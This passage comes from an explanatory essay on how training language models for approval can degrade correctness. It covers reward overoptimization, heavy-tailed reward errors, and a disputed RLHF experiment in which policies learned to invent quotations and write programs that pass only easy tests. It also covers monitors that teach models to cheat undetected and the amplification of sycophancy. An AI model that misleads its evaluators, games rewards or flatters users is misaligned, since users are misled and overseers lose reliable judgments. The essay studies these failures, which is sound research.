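| Nothing | .60 | 1.06 |
| Unrelated variation, variance 1 | .42 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated variation, variance 3 | .30 | 0.53 |
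| More polish for wrong answers (−0.8T) | −.24 | −0.43 |

A judge who noticed the change could rely less on the cue, or reverse it in the last case, but noticing doesn't restore the lost information. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a similar problem in economics. People in its model differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability", which affects how easily they can raise their action to impress observers. As the stakes rise or manipulation becomes easier, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. This happens even though observers in equilibrium already take gaming into account.

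For a chatbot, the natural action corresponds to the cue as the model would have shown it before training on approval, and that training raises the stakes. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. Similarly, if developers start to train on a cue that users have learned to trust, it may become less useful to those users too.

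### When every answer has the cue

A cue can also become so common that it no longer helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In the earlier batch of 100 answers, 40 of the 50 correct answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones contained a quotation, for a validity of .60. If 49 of the correct answers and 45 of the wrong ones contain a quotation after training, validity falls to .17. If all 100 contain one, the cue no longer varies, so the correlation is undefined and a judge learns nothing from seeing a quotation.

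This saturation is not always a bad sign, because quotations would also stop distinguishing between answers if every answer were correct and well sourced. But a judge can't tell from the quotations whether that has happened.

Something like saturation may be happening to the phrase "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that papers on language technology used it 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. Raters behind open preference datasets favor responses with the phrase, and open reward models score them higher. When two of the researchers labeled a sample of uses without knowing the source of each, they found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026.

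They conjecture that the habit comes from training on pairs of responses. A rater may reward the contrast in a single response, where it presumably looks careful, but never have to read it on every page. The evidence concerns annoyance, not correctness, and the phrase is far from appearing in every sentence. Still, the example suggests how a cue could become saturated without any single comparison revealing the problem.

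### Errors with heavy tails

The remaining mechanism concerns extremely high scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the judge's score as V + X, where V is an answer's true worth and X is the judge's error. They ask what V to expect at such scores.

This depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones almost never occur, so an answer needs real merit as well as a lucky error to get an extreme score. Such a distribution has light tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are rare but still much more common than answers of huge merit. Then almost every extreme score belongs to an ordinary answer with an enormous error. If V and X are independent and the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V,

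lim (t → ∞) E[V | V + X ≥ t] = E[V]

As the required score t rises without limit, the average worth of the answers that reach it returns to the average for all answers. In that limit, selecting for approval no longer makes answers more correct on average.

For a simpler example, suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that adds 100 standard deviations to its score. Choosing the best of 10 answers raises true worth by 1.52 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 100 raises it by 2.27. With 1,000 answers the gain falls to 1.37, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of them contains the phrase, and such an answer always scores highest. The chosen answer's score rises throughout. The errors in this example are all the same size, but with a heavy tail, searching longer finds larger and larger ones.

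The usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting model doesn't prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high rewards but found none that would make the strategy worthwhile. So heavy tails probably don't explain the failures of ordinary reward models, although Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

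Light tails are safe only if the errors are also independent of true worth. Suppose true worth follows a standard normal distribution and the judge makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. These errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of worth. Almost all of the extreme scores go to middling answers, because only their scores can differ from their worth. Kwa and colleagues use this example and give the limit of average worth as zero, but it is 1, since the better middling answers need a smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, worth stops rising while approval continues to climb.

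### Where the peak lies

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. They couldn't afford to buy enough human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" judge and treated its score as the truth. The gold judge labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. As they optimized harder, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

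They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization counts against it.

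Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d can be converted into a number of answers. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers.

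Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

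Regression to the mean can't explain the fall, because under normality it shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to a shift toward answers unlike the reward model's training answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model might keep favoring length after it stops improving answers. They didn't expect policies to actively manipulate the reward model, because the models of 2022 were too weak for that, and they warned against extrapolating their curves to stronger models.

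A more basic reason for caution is that the gold judge's score is itself a form of approval. The experiment showed that optimizing against an imperfect copy of a judge can eventually lower the original judge's approval. A wrong answer that also fooled the gold judge counted as an improvement.

### What later work changed

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference data, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too. They measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, so the measure was again a model's approval.

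Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Suppose the worth of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so even someone who used them perfectly could only pick the best of 2M answers, which is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. The KL limit, K, caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations, and the smaller cap applies. Optimizing further than the labels support brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

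Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in log M, without the square root, fitted just as well here, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the formula is right, then when the number of labels limits the gain, doubling that gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

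*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that when developers correct for a feature that a reward model overrates, the optimization pressure can move to another cue that correlates with it. In one run, a penalty on length made answers shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

They also prove that developers can't reliably detect this from a fixed set of test answers, even if they know the true worth of every answer in the set. The new problem shows up only in the answers the policy writes after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule it out. They propose testing the trained policy's own answers and tracking several cues at once, which follows the same logic as Brunswik's rule of representative design.

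Automatic monitors that look for cheating have a similar weakness. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works early in training may therefore fail later.

### Stopping short of the peak

Optimists can accept most of this and still favor approval training. In Gao's experiments the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer can stop training while it is still helping. Christiano partly agrees. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

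In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty made the policy settle sooner but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They concluded that the penalty worked much like early stopping, but noted that this might depend on their training settings.

A policy optimized past the peak can still be better than the one it started from. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count a policy as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy leaves it worse than that starting policy. On Gao's best-of-n curve, this happens only when the policy's distance from the starting policy is more than twice the distance to the peak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same standard and proves that, under its assumptions, optimizing a reward repaired with feedback won't leave the policy worse than the reference policy,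 though the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Limiting the range of the reward helps with heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case, and a judge who can only accept or reject an answer already gives one. But many answers may then reach the top score, and the judge's verdicts can't be used to tell them apart.

Fresh labels do more, at least on paper. Suppose a developer stops k times along the way to collect new judgments and train a new reward model, covering an equal share of the distance d in each round. Gao and colleagues calculate that the gain from reinforcement learning becomes

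R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add, neither of which they tested over repeated rounds.

It also looks far more optimistic than the formula from Aouad and colleagues, in which extra labels help little. But their formula assumes that all comparisons are chosen in advance. Fresh labels cover answers that the policy has since learned to give, where the old reward model is likely to be least reliable. One of these labels may help much more than another label on an answer from the starting model. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

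All of these methods require the developer to know roughly where the peak is. The reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so the developer needs a better, separate check. In the laboratory that check was the gold judge, but in practice it is usually people, who also supply the new labels. New labels can correct a reward model that predicts its raters' judgments poorly, but if training has made wrong answers more convincing to the raters themselves, the new labels will contain the same mistake.

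## Does approval training make wrong answers more convincing? A disputed experiment

Gao's experiments could not detect answers that fool people, because a model supplied the "true" score. Detecting such answers requires people to judge a policy's work before and after training, on questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People accepted many more of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained, although its accuracy rarely improved. In December 2025, three other researchers argued that much of this effect may come from faults in the training code.

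### Tasks, rewards and evaluators

The first task was reading comprehension on the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,750 words). Wen and colleagues cut the four answer options for each question down to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. The second task was programming, using problems from the APPS benchmark. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

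Both policies had 7 billion parameters. One started from Meta's Llama 2 and the other from DeepSeek-Coder. Wen and colleagues first trained each to imitate example answers, then optimized it with reinforcement learning against one of three rewards:

- A general reward model for the reading task learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.
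- A task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, which came from an earlier debate experiment by Khan and colleagues.
- For programming there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a rule took its place. A program earned 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The rule imitated what people did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at .59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (.63). Human verdicts correlated with real correctness at only .49, which is the evaluators' achievement and is close to Karelaia and Hogarth's average of .55.

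For the reading task, 35 freelancers hired through Upwork saw the passage, the question, both options and the policy's argument. They had three minutes per question, enough for someone who reads 250 words a minute to get through about a fifth of an average passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. Evaluators stated their confidence that each answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

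### More approval without more correct answers

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The table's error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, whether they accepted an incorrect answer or rejected a correct one.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
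| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 of the 250 in each setting. The rise therefore can't be due to the trained policy failing on different questions.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Since the reading policy was right about half the time, this rate also implies that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones.

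Wen and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. Those on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after training, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

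A control run used the true labels as the reward. This time correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. For the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. The control run suggests that the problem lay in the reward, since the same algorithm could make a policy more accurate with a better reward.

### How the wrong answers misled

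Both versions of the reading policy made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy chose the wrong option and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In other cases, the policy quoted real fragments of the passage that did not support its answer. These quotations were harder to dismiss because an evaluator who looked them up would find them.

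Arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it usually defended the same option throughout, even when that option was wrong, so consistency became a less useful sign of a correct answer.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier policy's program, yet only the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator tried. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so evaluators relied more on testing. It also avoided the lines that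 people check first, such as ones that might read past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on this policy it did little better than guessing.

The experiment became a standard reference. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training, called it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" that a flawed reward can push a policy into a worse style of behavior. Wen and colleagues had described their setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, and the critics challenged that description.

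### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment before they wrote their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* It appeared on LessWrong on December 1, 2025, and they presented another version at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat, as in the original experiment. But the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

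Looking for the cause, they found that the code gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of each story. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories as lacking enough information.

The reward models had even less information. They scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, without seeing any of the story. Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper doesn't mention this. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text never discusses the omission or how it might affect the results.

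A policy that answered correctly whenever the shortened story contained the answer, about 12% of the time, and guessed otherwise would have an accuracy of roughly .12 + .88 × .5, or 56%. By Chandna and colleagues' account, the original policy started at about 52%, so a gain of more than a few points was unlikely under any reward. The policy could still exceed 56% if partial clues or the wording of the options made its guesses better than chance. The control run with true labels did raise correctness, so if it used the same shortened stories, the policy must have learned to use some cues of this kind.

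### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They also changed the policy's prompt so that it had to reason before choosing an answer, rather than choose first and argue for its choice afterwards. The new reward model prompt also described a system that marks which quotations occur in the story.

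This time the reward and accuracy rose together. The critique gives two sets of accuracy figures, a rise from 36% to 70% over the course of training and a rise from 49% before training to 72% after. The two sets differ mainly in the starting figure. With two options, 36% is well below chance, which suggests that many early answers counted as wrong because they were incomplete or badly formatted. Chandna and colleagues do report that early in training the policy sometimes ran out of space before giving its choice. The 49% is probably the better baseline for reading ability, and it puts the gain at 23 points instead of 34. Either gain is far larger than anything in the original experiment.

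Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also ran an ablation, which removes one part of a setup to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories accounted for most of the gain. But reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls, did not come back.

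This complicates their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original runs. If it was, removing the information again should have brought the hacking back. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too, and they didn't test which. For example, if genuine quotations were still marked in the ablation, inventing quotations would have earned less reward even with the story hidden.

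Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, which excludes Wen and colleagues' main finding that human approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. The ablated policy may likewise have become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Testing this would have required human evaluators, and the rerun had none.

Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task, because a single run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end processors and they had an academic budget. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users. But they argue that this experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with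 paid raters, and probably exaggerates it.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique. They call the experiment a model organism, meaning a system built with a particular fault so researchers can study it. They say they designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception of humans. They never prompted the policy to deceive, gave it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They also defend the hidden story as realistic, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. They note that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

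The point about hurried raters has some merit. The experiment's evaluators could read only a fraction of each passage in three minutes, and raters in industry may have no more time. But even a hurried rater can look up one quotation, which makes inventing quotations risky, whereas a reward model that isn't given the story can never check. The raters who produced the task-specific data could also check answers better than the model trained on their verdicts, since they had no time limit and, according to Chandna and colleagues, had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations.

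The reply is weaker when applied to the policy, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold the story from the system that has to answer. Users who ask a chatbot about a document normally supply it, and a policy without the document has no honest way to earn a high score.

### What was left for training to improve

Under the lens model, hiding the story removes the most valid cues, such as whether a quotation is genuine and whether the passage supports the conclusion. The reward model's predictability, R_e, is then close to zero however well it was trained. Its scores still vary with how fluent an argument is, so the policy can continue to raise them.

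As in the earlier calculation about easily produced cues, a cue adds little to approval if the judge gives it little weight or if it is hard for the policy to produce. Both were true of real evidence in the reading experiment. The reward model couldn't distinguish real evidence from invented evidence, so it gave real evidence no extra weight, and the policy had no access to the story, so it could hardly produce real evidence. Either fault alone would have reduced the contribution of real evidence to almost nothing. With both, training could improve only the persuasive cues. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, because the measure had little connection with the truth to begin with.

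Unlike the judge used in training, the human evaluators had the passage in front of them. They rejected more than half of the policy's wrong answers before it was trained, but only about a third afterward. Persuasive habits that the policy learned from a judge without the evidence therefore also worked on people who had it but were short of time. The critique doesn't refute this finding, but it does limit it to training on a judge who cannot check the answers, which is a narrower case than RLHF in general.

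The programming result holds up better. Its reward did contain a valid cue, because a program that fails an easy test is certainly wrong. Training then produced wrong programs that pass easy tests, which made passing them weaker evidence of correctness. Critics of approval training expect good cues to fail in this way. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. A more serious limitation is that the reward was a fixed rule based on two tests. Few developers would train a programming model on two tests when they could run all 34.

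### Follow-ups with AI judges

The closest follow-ups from 2026 replace the human evaluators with language models. These models see the whole question, so the follow-ups help show whether the effect requires hidden evidence.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own judgments of its answers as the reward. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, rose from 65% to 91%, an increase about as large as the one among Wen and colleagues' reading evaluators. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from accuracy.

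This shows that the effect can occur when nothing is hidden from the judge, but Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points, because there were fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate judges and let the policies show their working. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, acceptance rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. In one accepted solution, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, an error the judge could have found by adding the numbers in the solution.

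Wang's control is a reason not to read too much into flat accuracy. With true labels as the reward, the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) gained 5.4 points, so the judge had probably held it back. The smaller one (0.5 billion) gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from no gain. It may have been unable to learn much in such a short run, whatever the reward. The same may be true of the reading policy, with its shortened stories.

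Larger models behave somewhat differently. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In their baseline runs, the judge read the question and the policy's solution. Accuracy rose from a little below 67% to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's achievement declined steadily. Approval training helped at first, as in Chandna and colleagues' rerun, but the judge became less reliable as training went on.

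These judges could see the whole problem but couldn't always check the solution, much like Lang and Forré's evaluator with the mathematical proof. Full access to the evidence is evidently not enough for a weak judge. We don't yet know whether it is enough for people, since none of the three studies involved human evaluators. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from ordinary assistant tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating from evaluators, but when tested on advising shoppers, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. The test did not measure how often this language misled anyone.

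### An experiment that would decide it

Wen and colleagues showed that training against a judge without the evidence can make wrong answers more convincing to people who have the evidence but little time. Chandna and colleagues showed that a policy can become much more accurate when both it and its reward model have access to the evidence. These findings are compatible, and a single policy could even become both more accurate and more misleading.

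If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. Users would be somewhat better off on average, but they and any raters the developer asked for fresh labels would have a harder time catching the remaining errors.

To settle the dispute, researchers could train the same starting policy in four ways, giving the story to the policy only, the reward model only, both, or neither. A fifth run would use true labels, and all five would use the same model and prompts. Human evaluators with access to the story would judge the answers, some with three minutes and some with no time limit. The researchers would then compare false positive rates on questions that the policy gets wrong both before and after training.

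If that rate rises only when the story is hidden, the original reading result was mostly a product of missing inputs. If it also rises when both the policy and the reward model have the full story, approval training makes wrong answers more convincing even under good conditions, and the results from evaluators without a time limit would show whether more time reverses the effect. The study would have to be larger than the first one. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise, it would need almost 400 verdicts on wrong answers for each version of the policy. At 70% accuracy and one verdict per answer, that would take about 1,300 questions.

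## Do the errors come from human raters or from the models trained on their ratings?

In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the reward model wasn't given the story, so it lacked a cue that the human raters had. Something similar can happen wherever developers use RLHF, because a reward model trained to predict human ratings may rely on different cues from the raters. If wrong answers get high scores, the raters may have approved of such answers, or the reward model may have learned their preferences inaccurately. These problems need different remedies, because giving raters better evidence won't fix a reward model that predicts their ratings poorly. Improving those predictions, in turn, will make the reward model reproduce the raters' mistakes more closely.

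Developers often check a reward model by how well it predicts raters' choices, which says surprisingly little about correctness. Suppose the raters' verdicts correlate at .55 with correctness, and the reward model's scores correlate at .80 with the verdicts. The correlation between the scores and correctness can then lie anywhere in the range

.55 × .80 ± √(1 − .55²) × √(1 − .80²)

which runs from −.06 to .94. It is .44 if the part of the scores that the verdicts don't explain has nothing to do with correctness. It is higher if the reward model mainly removes the raters' inconsistencies, like the regressions that Karelaia and Hogarth substituted for judges, and lower if the model relies on misleading cues that the raters ignored.

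### How firmly raters hold their preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. On a fifth of the trials, Wu then presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

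Psychologists call this choice blindness, and they had already found it at a similar rate when people chose between photographs of faces. But 91% is not the error rate of the labels, because the swap came after participants had chosen and could no longer compare the two answers, and nobody reverses raters' choices in ordinary data collection. Some participants who didn't object to the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The experiment mainly shows that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of why they chose an answer, so asking for explanations is a poor way to check labels.

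A less dramatic result from the same study is better evidence about the labels themselves. Participants agreed with the choices already recorded in a public Anthropic dataset on only 56.1% of pairs. If one answer in each pair is better, and two raters make independent mistakes equally often, this agreement rate implies that each rater picks the better answer about 67% of the time.

Independent mistakes weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, and someone then reverses 16% of the labels at random. The better answer now wins 77% of comparisons, and the gap between their scores in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 2.20 to 1.22. The better answer still scores higher, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise.

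Wu trained two small reward models on partly reversed labels and found much the same. The average score gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. With 10% reversed, the models' accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell by only 0.9 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the problem. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more damage than reversing a random 30%, and nearly destroyed the signal in both models. All the errors on those pairs were in the same direction, so more labels of the same kind would not have averaged them out.

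The errors to worry about are therefore the ones that many raters share. Sycophancy is the best-known candidate. Sharma and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The raters had written the prompts themselves, so the user's beliefs were usually their own. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that a rater may favor a supportive answer out of tact, without sharing the belief, or may hold the same misconception and favor the answer that seems right.

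Working conditions could also cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long exposure to stressful or distressing work might shift what many raters reward in the same direction. Checks of agreement between raters would miss this shift because the raters would still agree. So far, this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

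### What reward models make of the ratings

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. To make each pair, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting were less likely to distort the comparison. In one example of added jargon, a plain answer about how exercise helps blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

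On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−.12) and a clear positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+.36). Across four reward models, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

The figures for jargon suggest how such a gap arises. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers probably comes with expertise or detail, and the raters may have been rewarding those. The labels alone don't show which quality the raters liked, and the reward models learned to reward jargon itself.

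A reward model with a strong preference may be imitating people accurately. The models chose the version formatted as a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often.

For sycophancy, it is harder to tell whether the errors come from the raters or the reward models. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Yet the models and the human majority disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs, not far below the 50% expected if their choices were unrelated. This may be because the raters had little consensus among themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement among the three raters as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a split one. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, and on sycophancy the raters, who could also declare a tie, averaged 74%. The majority vote was therefore a poor standard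 for judging the reward models.

The evidence that the errors come from reward models is stronger for vagueness. The raters' agreement on vagueness was 86%, but the models disagreed with the majority of raters on more than half of the pairs. Those raters were the researchers themselves, because many of the questions required expertise.

All of these figures measure distance from people's preferences, not from the truth. A long answer that people dislike may be more accurate than a short one. The participants also weren't the raters whose choices had trained the reward models, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups. But reward models can pick up preferences that their labels don't support. When Wu reversed half the labels at random, leaving no information about quality, a reward model's scores correlated with length at .39, compared with .16 for clean labels. Retraining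 on rewritten pairs brought the models closer to people on some features, which suggests that part of the problem is fixable.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Even a reward model that copied its raters perfectly could make a policy far more sycophantic than the raters' choices would suggest. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. As before, optimizing with the KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight

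w = e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities. The new rate of agreement is therefore E[A × w] / E[w], with both averages taken over the starting policy's answers. Subtracting the old rate, E[A], gives

change in agreement = (E[A × w] − E[A] × E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(A, w) / E[w]

Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when the starting policy's agreeing answers have a larger average weight than its other answers.

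When β is large and optimization is therefore weak, w is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ Cov(A, r) / β = p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

where p is the starting rate of agreement. The sign depends only on the gap between the two averages, so the policy starts to agree more if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average.

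Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time. Optimization raises the rate of agreement to 34% with β = 1, 76% with β = 0.1, and 96% with β = 0.05. A rater preference too slight to notice in a single comparison can make agreement the policy's usual response, even if the reward model has no errors.

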